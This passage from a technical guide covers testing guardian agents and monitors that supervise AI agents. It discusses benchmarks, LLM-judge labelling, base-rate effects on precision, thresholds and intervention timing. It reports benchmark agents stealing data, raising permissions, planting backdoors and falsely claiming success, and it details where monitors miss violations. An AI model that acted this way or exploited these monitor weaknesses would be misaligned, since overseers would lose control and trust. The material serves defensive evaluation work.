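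Qwen3-14B did far better when it had to name the kind of risk, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that detailed categories help. But the gain was largely confined to the Qwen3 family. The balanced accuracy of gpt-oss-120b fell from 63% to 47%, although picking the right class out of five is also a harder task. The result shows that a guard's score can depend heavily on the wording of the question, so a tester has to keep the prompt constant and publish it.

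The two-way results don't support the paper's further claim that general models consistently beat specialised guardrails. With definitions, Granite and Llama Guard both reached a balanced accuracy of about 60%, ahead of most general models.

Across models, scores on TraceSafe correlated strongly with scores on a test of reading structured data (about 0.8) but hardly at all (0.05) with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safety training. These figures are rough because the sample is at most 20 models, but they fit the other evidence that a guard built for chat may read tool calls badly. Accuracy held steady as runs grew longer and improved in runs of 15 or more steps.

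Judging by the percentages, TraceSafe has only about 80 to 90 benign runs for most models, so one false alarm changes the false positive rate by more than a percentage point. TraceSafe can be used to identify a guard that interrupts half of all legitimate work, but not to distinguish a false positive rate of 0.5% from one of 1%.

Some of the labels are also debatable. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, took pairs of runs from the two TraceSafe categories that only remove information from a tool's definition. The messages and final action are identical within each pair. The three guards they tested did no better than chance at ranking the unsafe run higher. They interpret this as a weakness in how the guards produce verdicts, since they could recover the distinction from the models' internal states. A shop might reasonably reply that a correct refund isn't a violation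 just because a line is missing from the tool's documentation. Before using TraceSafe, a buyer should check which of its 12 types appear in the company's own requirements.

### ATBench, R-Judge and ASSEBench

Three other public sets label whole runs, so they can't show whether a guardian flagged the right step.

| | TraceSafe | ATBench | R-Judge | ASSEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Over 1,000 | 1,000 | 564 | 2,293 |
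| Unit of label | Step | Run | Run | Run |
| Source of runs | Edited agent runs | Written by a model | Recorded interactions | Interaction records with manual labels |
| Strong result from a general model | 83.6% balanced accuracy (Qwen3-14B) | 76.7% F1 (GPT-5.4) | 92.4% F1 (GPT-5.4) | 92.5% F1, security part only (Qwen3.5-397B) |
| Best result after training on part of the set | 90.1% macro-F1 | 95.0% macro-F1 | 98.0% macro-F1 | 89.8% macro-F1 |

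Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe runs. The last row comes from Jiao and Anderson, who trained small classifiers on the internal states of language models.

ATBench is the hardest of the three for general models. Its runs average nine turns, compared with five or six in the two older sets, and some contain a risk that takes effect only several turns later. GPT-5.4 scored 76.7%. It caught 87% of unsafe runs but also flagged about 40% of the safe ones, which lowered its precision to 68.5%.

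Scores for the same model on the same test set vary between papers. Zheng and colleagues report 69.8% F1 for GPT-5.4 on ATBench, seven points below the ATBench team's figure. If a vendor compares its new score with an older published one, the testing setup alone could account for a difference that large.

The best scores on R-Judge, which dates from 2024, are now close to the maximum. *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reached 96.3% F1 on it by showing a language model similar past cases and reasoning about them. A high score on R-Judge no longer separates good guards from mediocre ones, though a low score is still a warning.

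The same paper introduced ASSEBench, which has 817 records on security (deliberate attacks) and 1,476 on safety (unintended harm). Many of the published scores are for models such as Gemini 2, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4.1, and the 2026 results above have overtaken them. GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, so all these figures may understate what current general models can do.

ATBench has changed too. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *AgentDoG* (2026) used an earlier release, and the 1,000-run version replaced a set of 500. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) has since adapted it to those two agent systems. Anyone claiming an ATBench score should therefore name the release.

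### Tying labels to a written policy

Most public test sets use their makers' idea of what is unsafe. *GuardSet-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from more than 150 real policy documents in eight fields, including finance, law and human resources. A model extracted over 1,000 rules from these documents. Language models with weak safety training then wrote examples that broke a given rule, and a second prompt turned each into a safe example on the same topic. The set contains more than 100,000 items.

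Because each unsafe item belongs to a rule, the tester can see which part of the policy a guard doesn't cover. Llama Guard 4, one of the 19 guards in the study, scored 65.9% F1 on rules for online communities and 5.3% on the EU AI Act. Granite Guardian's 3B model scored 90.4% in finance and 63.8% in code generation.

These guards date from 2025 or earlier, and the test items are statements, requests and conversations, with no tool calls. So the shop can't use the scores to choose a guardian, but it can copy the method. Each test case should include the number of the rule it tests, the policy version and the record that proves the label.

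### Using an LLM judge to label cases

People can't label 100,000 steps, so many testers use an LLM judge, a language model that grades test results in place of a human. The tester first has to test the judge as if it were another guardian. Two reviewers label a sample that includes plenty of violations and near misses, without seeing the judge's answers. The tester then calculates the share of violations that the judge marks as permitted and the share of permitted actions that it marks as violations. The tester needs both rates, rather than a single accuracy figure, because the two kinds of error distort different results. The tester has to repeat this check whenever the judge's model or prompt changes.

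Suppose a test has 1,000 violations and 1,000 permitted actions. The guardian catches 900 violations and wrongly flags five permitted actions, so its actual false positive rate is 0.5%. The judge is wrong on 5% of the violations and 5% of the permitted actions, independently of the guardian.

The judge labels 1,000 actions as permitted, but 50 of them are really violations. The guardian correctly flags about 45 of those 50, and each correct flag counts as a false alarm. Adding the roughly 5 genuine false alarms brings the total to about 50, so the measured false positive rate is 5%, ten times the true rate of 0.5%. Even a guardian with no false alarms would score 4.5%. A judge that is wrong in 5% of cases therefore can't establish a false positive rate of 0.5%.

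When violations are rare, the judge's errors mainly distort the measured detection rate. If only 200 of 10,000 actions are violations, the same judge labels 680 actions as violations, of which 490 are permitted. The guardian correctly passes nearly all of those 490, but they count as missed violations, so its measured detection rate drops from 90% to 26%. The measured false positive rate is 0.6%, close to the true 0.5%, but only because the judge and guardian make unrelated mistakes. If the judge also mistook all 49 of the guardian's false alarms for violations, the measured rate would be 0.1%. Shared mistakes are likely if both use the same underlying model.

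An error rate of 5% is optimistic by published standards. *DRAFT* (2026) reproduces overall ASSEBench results in which Gemini 2 agreed with the human labels on 73% of records by itself and 91.5% with the AgentAuditor method, so even the better result has an error rate of 8.5%.

Several judges can label each test case by majority vote. Another paper named TRACE, *TRACE* (2026), describes a safety benchmark that uses the majority label of three models. The models must quote supporting evidence, software checks that the quotation occurs in the source, and people label any item that lacks verifiable evidence. If three judges each had a 5% error rate and erred independently, their majority would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases. That is already too high to establish a rate of 0.5%, and real models often make the same mistakes, which makes a wrong majority more likely.

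Human time is usually better spent on cases where the judge and guardian disagree. In the balanced example, they disagree on about 195 of the 2,000 actions. If people review all of those correctly, the measured false positive rate returns to about 0.5% and the detection rate to about 90%. The reviewers should also check a random sample of cases where the judge and guardian agree, to find mistakes that both made. To show with 95% confidence that violations make up less than 0.1% of the actions labelled permitted, they would need to check about 3,000 of those actions and find no violations.

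### How a test set goes wrong

If the shop's clean runs come from its logs and its violations come from a language model, a guardian can separate them by style, such as tone or length. A sign of this problem is that a simple classifier does well with only message length and tool names. Another sign is that the guardian still catches wrong-account refunds after the tester removes the payment record, which is needed to identify them.

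A large drop in score on unfamiliar data is a weaker sign that a classifier has learned features peculiar to one dataset. One of Jiao and Anderson's classifiers scored 94.5% macro-F1 on ATBench after training on part of it, but 58.7% when they left ATBench out of training. On TraceSafe the score fell from 86.5% to 48.3%, while on R-Judge it fell only from 97.0% to 89.4%. The classifier had probably learned features peculiar to ATBench and TraceSafe. However, the benchmarks also define "unsafe" differently, which may explain some of the drop.

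If every permitted action in a test is an easy negative, such as a €20 refund on the day after delivery, the test will produce almost no false alarms. A sign of too many easy negatives is a false positive rate that is low overall but much higher on near misses, such as the approved €250 refund. The tester should report the two rates separately.

Anyone can download ATBench's test cases, so a vendor may have trained its guardian agent on them, perhaps without knowing. To check, the tester can write new cases that differ from the public ones only in names, amounts and wording, and see whether the score falls. Training data that only resembles the test cases may also raise a score. For example, StepGuard's training data follows ATBench's method of sampling tools and risks, and the two papers share several authors. StepGuard's accuracy on ATBench was 71.2%, against 65.9% for GPT-5.4 in the same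 test. Familiar material may have given StepGuard an advantage, though these scores are no evidence that it was trained on copied cases.

Disagreements that cluster on one rule are a sign of an *ambiguous policy*. The shop's policy allows refunds "within 30 days of delivery", and reviewers will split over a customer who asks on day 30 and gets the money on day 31. The policy's owner should settle such cases where possible. The rest can be labelled under both readings, as in ASSEBench, which flags ambiguous records and provides strict and lenient labels. *ToolSafe* (2026), which labels individual steps, has a loose mode that treats borderline actions as safe and an exact mode that keeps them as a third class. If guardian A beats guardian B under strict labels but loses under lenient ones, the shop has to decide what its rule means before it can choose a guardian.

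## Measuring missed violations and false alarms

Once the guardian has judged the labelled cases, the tester can count its misses and false alarms. Neither count means much without the other, because most guardians have a setting that trades one kind of error for the other. A guardian with good test scores can still be unusable in live operation if violations are rare there, because most of its alerts may then be false.

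### The threshold and the curve

The guardian flags every action whose score exceeds the threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. It runs from 0% on both rates, where the guardian flags nothing, to 100% on both, where it flags everything. A guardian that guesses at random follows the diagonal between those two points.

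*PromptShield* (2025) reports three points on the curve of PromptGuard, a small model that detects malicious instructions in text:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (default) | 22.8% | 2.9% |
| 0.999 | 17.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.99988 | 12.8% | 1.0% |

At a threshold of 0.999, the model still raised false alarms on 1.8% of harmless inputs. Lowering the false positive rate to 1% took a threshold even closer to 1, and by then the model had lost nearly half its detections. Testers should therefore choose a threshold by the error rates it produces. Newer versions performed better in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), where both Prompt Guard 2 models caught more than half of the attacks on two agent benchmarks with almost no false positives.

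A guardian that returns only "allow" or "deny" gives a single point instead of a curve, but the tester can sometimes recover a score from which to draw one. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026, *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*) tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt for having a language model judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. With an open model, they used the probability it gave to the answer "true" as the score. With a commercial model, they used the number of flagged steps in each run, which gives a coarser curve.

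The tester should choose the threshold on the released cases and then apply it unchanged to the sealed ones.

### What a 1% false positive rate does on a busy day

Suppose the online shop has grown and its agents now take 200,000 actions a day, and 1 in 1,000 breaks policy. The guardian has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Guardian flags | Guardian passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
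| Violation | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Permitted action | 1,998 | 197,802 | 199,800 |

Only 190 of the 2,188 alerts are real, so precision is about 9%. The general formula follows from the two cells in the "flags" column. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, real alerts make up b × d of all actions and false alarms make up (1 − b) × f. Therefore:

precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

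Half the alerts are real when the two terms are equal, which here requires a false positive rate of 0.00095 ÷ 0.999, or just under 0.1%. Better detection would barely improve precision. A guardian that caught all 200 violations at the same false positive rate would still have a precision of only 9.1%. Halving the false positive rate instead would raise precision to 16%.

The table gives precision for a guardian with 95% detection.

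| Base rate | 5% false positives | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (many test sets) | 95% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 49% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 9% | 49% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 9% | 49% |

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this argument to software that detects break-ins on computer networks. Axelsson imagined a small site that each day produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so 1 record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even if the software caught every intrusion, a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean that about two-thirds of its alarms were real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits the usefulness of such a system more than the detection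 rate does.

Research on guardians still often uses test sets with many violations. Abbasi and colleagues audited 11 evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. None varied that share. *StepShield* (2026) calculates precision at what it calls a realistic base rate, 8.1%, and reports 60% precision for an LLM judge that detects 95.4% of violations and has a false positive rate of 5.6%. At 1 violation in 1,000, the same rates would give a precision of 1.7%. Since nobody knows the base rate before deployment, the tester should report precision at several plausible ones.

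Precision also depends on how suspicious the permitted actions look. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs and 39% of harmless runs designed to look suspicious. If 2% of runs were hijacked, its precision would be 11.7% if all the other runs were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all designed to look suspicious. A vendor can therefore report three times the precision for the same product by testing it on easier cases.

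### Accuracy, F1 and the area under the curve

In the 200,000-action example, the guardian's accuracy is 99.0%. A guardian that never flags anything would score 99.9%.

F1, which combines precision and recall, avoids this problem because it leaves out the permitted actions that the guardian rightly passes. But it changes with the base rate because precision does. The shop's guardian would have an F1 of 0.97 on a test set that is half violations, but 0.16 in live use with the same error rates. F1 also weights precision and recall equally, which the shop has no reason to do. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of detectors for malicious instructions, found that even detectors with high F1 scores on held-out data gave near-certain attack scores to some harmless prompts that contained security vocabulary.

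The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) doesn't depend on the base rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen permitted action, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its weakness is that it covers every threshold, including those nobody would use. Nine-tenths of the curve's width lies at false positive rates above 10%, where the shop would get about 20,000 or more false alarms a day. Two hypothetical guardians show what this does to a comparison:

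| False positive rate | Detection, Guardian C | Detection, Guardian D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30% | 70% |
| 0.3% | 50% | 85% |
| 1% | 75% | 95% |
| 10% | 99% | 96% |
| 50% | 100% | 97% |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Guardian C has the higher AUROC, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% it would catch 60 of the day's 200 violations, while Guardian D would catch 140.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found similar gaps in real monitors called probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. One probe, which predicted whether an agent would carry out a planted instruction, had an AUROC of 0.92 over single attempts. With the threshold set to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Each case consisted of ten attempts, so part of the gap comes from the change of unit. In another experiment,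 training a probe for low false positive rates lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised detection from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. Gao had already seen the test results by then, and a version trained for a stricter limit did worse, so this shows only that AUROC and the detection rate can move in opposite directions.

A more useful headline figure is the detection rate at a stated low false positive rate. The shop can work out the false positive rate it can tolerate from the number of alerts its staff can review. If reviewers can read 400 alerts a day and up to 200 of them may be real, they can handle about 200 false alarms among 199,800 permitted actions, or 0.1%. The shop should therefore ask every vendor for the detection rate at a 0.1% false positive rate.

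### False alarms add up over a run

In the earlier example of 50 runs, a false positive rate of 5% by step became 65% by run. In longer runs, even a 1% rate per step is a problem. A clean run of 50 steps has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of finishing without a false alarm, so a guardian that stops a run at its first flag would stop about 39% of clean runs. To stop only 1% of them, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.02% per step.

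That calculation assumes that steps are independent, and they aren't. If an odd note in a customer's file makes step 8 look suspicious, the note is still in the record when the guardian checks step 9. False alarms therefore cluster in certain runs. As Gao points out, the per-step rate alone sets only upper and lower limits on the share of clean runs stopped. With a 1% rate over 50 steps, that share could be as low as 1%, if every step in an affected run raises a false alarm, or as high as 50%, if no run has more than one.

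Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured how far one monitor's flags departed from independence between calls. One agent repeatedly pressed another to reveal a secret, and a probe tried to predict each leak before the agent wrote it. In runs where the agent kept refusing, the probe scored a median of 23 calls. If it had flagged 5% of calls independently, 69% of those runs would have had at least one flag. The actual figure was 59%, so the monitor would still have interrupted most of the harmless runs. Raghav attributes the difference between the two figures to clustering, though some of it may come from the runs having different lengths.

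The tester can avoid the independence assumption by setting the threshold on whole runs. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, describe a method that works with any score:

1. Collect clean runs that nobody used to train the guardian.
2. For each run, record the highest suspicion score at any step.
3. Sort these maximum scores and set the threshold near the top of the list.

A run triggers an alarm exactly when its maximum score exceeds the threshold, so the method controls false alarms per run no matter how the steps depend on each other. If the shop sets the threshold at the highest maximum score from 299 clean runs, it can be 95% confident that the guardian will flag at most 1% of future clean runs. For a 5% limit, 59 clean runs are enough. With more runs than the minimum, the shop can choose a lower threshold and catch more violations. In one experiment, Gao had 372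 clean cases and could use the twelfth-highest score as the threshold for a 5% limit. In another, Gao had only 23 clean cases, too few even for a 10% limit, and declined to set a threshold.

The guarantee holds only if future runs resemble the calibration runs. In Gao's experiment with planted instructions, thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% of cases produced them in 19% to 20% of the test cases. Raghav used the probe's training episodes to set a threshold that would flag about 5% of harmless runs, but it flagged 29% of harmless runs in new episodes.

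A strict limit on false alarms per run also lowers the detection rate. Raghav's probe caught 82% of leaking calls at a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless control calls, but only 26% of leaking runs at a stricter threshold that flagged about 5% of harmless runs.

### How many cases are enough

If a guardian catches 16 of 20 violations, the exact 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 56% to 94%. If it catches 160 of 200, the interval narrows to about 74% to 85%. Small tests rarely support a ranking, as *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) acknowledges. It compared detectors of unauthorised agents on 12 agents and 9 harmless workloads. Two of the detectors each flagged 4 of the 9 harmless workloads, which is compatible with a false positive rate between 14% and 79%.

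Small tests can still reveal large differences. In *SafetyDrift* (2026), an LLM judge that saw three steps of context caught 58% of violations (interval 42% to 72%), while the interval for the paper's own monitor began at 83%. The test probably included only a few dozen violations, but the gap is too wide to be sampling error.

A guardian agent that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise them in use. If its true false positive rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent clean cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3 ÷ n, a result known as the rule of three. If a test of 250 clean cases produces no false alarms, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 1.2%. For the shop, with 95% detection and 1 violation in 1,000, precision could be anywhere from 7% to 100%.

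By the same rule, establishing a false positive rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean cases without a single false alarm. Planning for exactly 3,000 is risky, because a guardian with a true rate of 0.05%, twice as good as required, would have a 78% chance of raising at least one false alarm and failing. A larger test can allow for a few:

| False alarms seen | Clean cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence |
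|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

The tester must choose the number of cases in advance, since anyone who keeps adding cases until the result looks good will eventually pass a bad guardian.

To measure the false positive rate, the shop can run the guardian on 10,500 unlabelled actions from its logs and review only those the guardian flags, instead of labelling them all by hand. If 1 action in 1,000 is a violation and the false positive rate is under 0.1%, that means reviewing about 20 alerts. The shop can count the unflagged actions as permitted, because the few missed violations among them hardly change the total. Finding those missed violations requires other methods.

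All these figures assume independent cases, but steps from the same run are not independent. Suppose a guardian is tested on 100 clean runs of 50 steps each and raises 50 false alarms, ten in each of five runs. The false positive rate is 1% of steps. Treating all 5,000 steps as independent gives an interval of 0.7% to 1.3%, which is much too narrow.

The bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, can account for the clustering if it draws whole runs. The tester picks 100 runs at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, keeps all the steps of each and recalculates the rate. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give the interval, here about 0.2% to 2.0%. A clean run and its edited copies should go into or stay out of each resample together. Abbasi and colleagues similarly resampled their recorded runs by user task.

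Resampling can't help when a test has no false alarms, because every resample will also have none. In that case the tester should count runs rather than steps. If those 250 clean cases were steps from only ten runs, up to 26% of runs could still have false alarms.

### Setting the threshold from costs

To choose a point on the curve, the shop needs to know what each error costs. Suppose a wrongly held action costs €2 in delay and annoyance, a minute of review costs €1 and each alert takes three minutes to review. At three of Guardian D's thresholds, a day of 200,000 actions looks like this:

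| Threshold | Missed violations | False alarms | Review time | Cost of delays and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (70% detection, 0.1% false positives) | 60 | 200 | 17 hours | €1,419 |
| Medium (85%, 0.3%) | 30 | 599 | 38 hours | €3,507 |
| Loose (95%, 1%) | 10 | 1,998 | 109 hours | €10,560 |

Moving from the strict threshold to the medium one prevents another 30 violations for an extra €2,088, or about €70 each. Moving from medium to loose prevents another 20 at about €353 each. If the typical violation is a refund to the wrong account, averaging €80, the medium threshold is the cheapest of the three. The shop should choose the strict threshold if a miss costs €20, and the loose one if a miss means a data leak that costs €1,000 to clean up.

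If the guardian's score is a true probability that the action is a violation, you can calculate the threshold for flagging directly from these costs. Flagging an action costs €3 for the review, plus €2 if the action was permitted. Passing it costs nothing if it was permitted and the full cost of a miss if it was a violation. If a miss costs €80, flagging is cheaper on average when the probability exceeds 5 ÷ 82, or about 6%.

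Few scores can be trusted as probabilities. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that a detector could look well calibrated across all inputs, meaning that its scores matched the actual frequency of attacks, and still be badly miscalibrated on the attacks alone. Harmless inputs far outnumber attacks, so confident misses have little effect on the overall measure, and even less as attacks become rarer. Counting errors at each threshold, as in the table, does not require treating the scores as probabilities.

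If nobody can estimate what a missed violation costs, the shop can set a fixed amount of review instead. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) took this approach when testing a detector for runs in which an agent wrongly claims success. When the detector could flag 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false claims, and half of its alerts were correct. Those figures imply that about 7% of the runs contained a false claim. The shop couldn't use the same 10% limit, because it would produce 20,000 alerts a day for at most 200 violations.

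### Whether to put detection or false alarms first

People who put detection first point out that missed violations usually do more harm than false alarms. Wrongly holding a refund delays a customer by a few minutes, but a shop can't recall a leaked customer database. This priority can lead to many false alarms, however. In an account published on DZone, a site for software developers, an engineer tuned a commercial guardrail to miss no dangerous action in a set of 100 prompts, and it wrongly flagged 40% of the harmless ones, including requests that only listed resources. The guardrail might also still miss some dangerous actions. Zero misses in 100 dangerous prompts would be consistent with a miss rate of 3%, and only some of these prompts were dangerous, so the true rate could be even higher.

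The argument for putting false alarms first is that an alert protects nobody unless somebody acts on it. Axelsson believed that a security officer who received mostly false alarms would learn to ignore them all. He found no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false. This evidence is indirect and doesn't establish 50% as a hard limit for people who review agents.

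The effect on the shop could still be large. At the loose threshold, the guardian flags 190 of the 200 violations, but if tired reviewers wrongly approve 30% of those, they stop only 133. Careful reviewers at the strict threshold would stop 140 with less than a sixth of the work. The cost table assumes that reviewers never wrongly approve a violation, so it makes the loose threshold look better than it is.

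*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a dilemma in computer networks. Acting on every alert is expensive when intruders are rare, but ignoring the alerts makes the detector useless.

Catching violations should take priority when the harm is irreversible and there are few enough alerts for people to read properly. Avoiding false alarms should take priority when the harm is modest or reversible and the guardian checks a large volume of routine work. Most companies have both kinds of action, so they shouldn't use one threshold for everything. If only 2,000 of the shop's 200,000 daily actions send money, a 1% false positive rate on those produces about 20 false alarms a day, or an hour of review. The shop can use the loose threshold for those 2,000 actions and the strict one for the remaining 198,000.

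The threshold can also depend on what an alert triggers. Raghav recommends a lenient threshold for sending a single call to review and a strict one, set per run, for halting the agent. The reviewer needs information that the first check didn't have, such as the drafted reply. When Raghav required a text check on the same input to agree before halting, the best combination caught 9 of 38 leaking runs, compared with 10 for the probe alone.

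## Measuring whether it acts in time and what it costs the supervised agent

The detection rates so far count a violation as caught whenever the guardian flags it, even if the shop's money is already gone. Acting in time also requires checks that delay the agent, and a wrong block can disrupt a task that was going well. A tester can measure timing by replaying recorded runs, but needs a running agent to measure how the guardian affects the agent's work.

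### Replaying runs one step at a time

In a replay test, the tester feeds a recorded run to the guardian one step at a time, as if it were happening live. If the agent proposes a refund at step 4, for example, the guardian receives steps 1 to 3 with their results and the proposed refund call, but not the result of that call or anything later. It gives a verdict before the tester moves on to step 5. If the guardian received the whole run at once, it could judge the refund using later evidence, such as a complaint about it at step 9.

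The tester also needs to know the step at which the supervised agent first breaks the policy in each bad run. For edited runs, the tester already knows this because they chose where to put the violation.

*StepShield* defines two timing measures for such tests. Call the step of the first violation r and the step of the guardian's first flag d. The Early Intervention Rate (EIR) is the share of flagged bad runs in which the flag comes at the violation or at most k steps later:

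EIR = (bad runs with r ≤ d ≤ r + k) ÷ (bad runs with any flag)

The Intervention Gap is the average of d − r over the same flagged runs. A flag before step r earns no credit in the EIR, because at that point the agent has done nothing wrong. Five invented runs show how the measures behave with k = 3, StepShield's default:

| Bad run | First violation (r) | First flag (d) | Gap | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
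| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | +2 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | +6 | No, late |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | −5 | No, premature |
| 5 | 5 | Never | – | No, missed |

The guardian flags four of the five runs, a detection rate of 80%. Two of those four flags come in time, so the EIR is 0.5. The Intervention Gap averages only 0.75 steps because the premature flag in run 4 nearly cancels the late one in run 3. A tester should therefore publish the whole spread of gaps along with the average.

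The EIR ignores bad runs that the guardian never flags, so a guardian that flags only one bad run in 100, but does so in time, scores a perfect 1. Multiplying the EIR by the detection rate gives the share of all bad runs caught in time, which is 1% for this guardian.

The right value of k depends on how quickly an action becomes irreversible. StepShield allows three steps for a person or an automatic switch to halt the agent after an alert. That may be reasonable for an agent that copies a database piece by piece. A refund goes out immediately, so only k = 0 is useful for the shop, and at k = 0 the guardian catches one run in five.

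### What StepShield found

*StepShield* contains 9,429 runs of coding agents. The team started from 127 patterns of misbehaviour, some of which it had seen in working systems, and had GPT-4o and Claude 3 write matched pairs of runs. In each pair, one agent completes the task faithfully and the other misbehaves at a labelled step, for example by stealing data, raising its own permissions or installing a hidden backdoor. The main results come from 216 runs, half of them with misbehaviour, based on patterns that the team had not used to develop its detectors.

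The team tested four detectors. One matches the agent's text against 847 patterns, and another enforces 23 categories of rule, such as a ban on writing files outside a given folder. The third is an LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which reads each proposed step along with the five before it. The fourth is a hybrid that uses the pattern matcher for clear cases and sends the rest to the judge.

| Detector | Detection rate | Clean runs flagged | EIR (k = 3) | Intervention Gap | All bad runs caught in time |
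|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | −0.4 | 85% |
| 847-rule matcher | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | −5.0 | 20% |
| 23 rule categories | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 | −5.3 | 2% |
| Hybrid | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | −2.7 | 30% |

The matcher's detection rate is only nine points below the judge's, mainly because it flagged nearly everything. Its patterns also matched ordinary code, so its first flag came on average five steps before the violation. In live use, it would have stopped most of these agents while they were still doing their assigned work.

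The judge's timing varied with the type of violation. Its EIR was 1.00 for supply chain attacks, destructive actions and hijacked computing resources, but 0.78 for data theft and 0.72 for raised permissions. Each figure is based on about 18 bad runs.

As the previous section showed, the judge's precision would fall from about 60% at a base rate of 8.1% to about 15% at 1% and under 2% at 0.1%. These figures count a premature flag on a bad run as a correct alert. If only flags in time count, precision is 54% at a base rate of 8.1%, 13% at 1% and 1.5% at 0.1%.

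### Reasons to doubt the StepShield figures

The judge's false positive rate of 5.6% comes from six false alarms in 108 clean runs, so the true rate could be from about 2% to 12%. At a base rate of 1%, precision could then range from 8% to 32%.

The same judge did much worse on a larger set of 1,278 runs. It detected 62% of bad runs and flagged 36.4% of clean ones, with an EIR of 0.59, so it caught about 37% of bad runs in time. The pattern matcher flagged only 18.6% of clean runs, about half the judge's rate. The team had developed its detection patterns on the templates behind this set, and argues that this made the clean runs artificially easy for the matcher and artificially hard for the judge. The first claim makes sense, since rules tuned on certain templates will tend to leave similar runs alone, but it's less obvious why the same templates should be hard for a judge. The gap between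 flagging 5.6% and 36.4% of clean runs is too wide to be chance, so the judge's performance depends heavily on which batch of generated runs it reads, and nobody knows which batch is more like a real company's agents.

The runs are also short, at 3 to 20 steps, and tidier than real logs. The labels may be less reliable than the main text suggests. It says that annotators reviewed every run, but according to the appendix, four of the paper's authors reviewed only the runs flagged by an automatic check and 20% of the rest. A label that is wrong by one step makes little difference to the EIR at k = 3 but could change it a lot at k = 0.

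StepShield is good evidence against relying on broad text patterns to time an intervention, but it does not test rules like the shop's. Its broadest claim, that pattern-based monitors as a class are unsuited to real-time oversight, is based on two rule sets, both built by the team that tested them, and a hybrid that contains one of the two. Patterns that search the text of code will often match something harmless. The shop's rule, which holds any refund over €100 without an entry in the approval log, reads structured fields and can fire only when the agent proposes such a refund. If the log is right, the rule's gap is zero.

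### Running the agent with and without the guardian

In a replay, the recorded agent makes the same next call whatever the guardian decides. A live agent might respond to a block by finding a permitted alternative, repeating the call, trying something worse or giving up.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) replays unguarded runs from τ²-bench, a public set of customer-service tasks, through a guard that checks tool calls against formally written policy rules. The guard would have denied about 500 calls as invalid or out of order, and others for different reasons, but only 33 of all these calls had executed and changed anything. Counting every denial as a prevented violation would therefore overstate the benefit at least fifteenfold. On a separate set of medical tasks, the guard denied a patient's registration, and most later calls then failed because the patient didn't exist.

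A with-and-without test measures these effects directly:

1. Choose tasks of three kinds: ordinary ones, ones that tempt the agent to break policy, and permitted ones that look suspicious.
2. Run each task several times without the guardian and several times with it, using the same agent and settings and resetting the sandbox each time.
3. Check in the systems' own records whether the agent completed the task and whether it broke policy.
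4. Count the tasks that changed from failure to success and from success to failure.

The repetitions matter because agents give different results on the same task. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on each of 100 tasks and fails about 20 of them. If the tester reruns only those 20 with a guardian that does nothing, about 16 will succeed, and the guardian will seem to have rescued 80% of the failures. If the tester also reran the original successes, about 16 of them would fail. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes the effect smaller, but the tester can only measure it by running a second batch without the guardian.

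### GuardianAgentBench

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with and without a guardian on 580 office scenarios in areas such as email, calendars and customer service. In 182 of them, a tool returns a problematic result, such as an error, incomplete data or a hidden instruction.

Most of the study evaluates agents rather than guardians. It compares six models on three agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools, and the best combination solved about 75% of scenarios. The guardian part uses one framework, LlamaIndex, and checks every proposed tool call for invalid arguments, required tools that the agent has skipped, and redundant calls. When a check fails, the agent receives the reason and can retry twice. If both retries fail, the system blocks the call and alerts a person.

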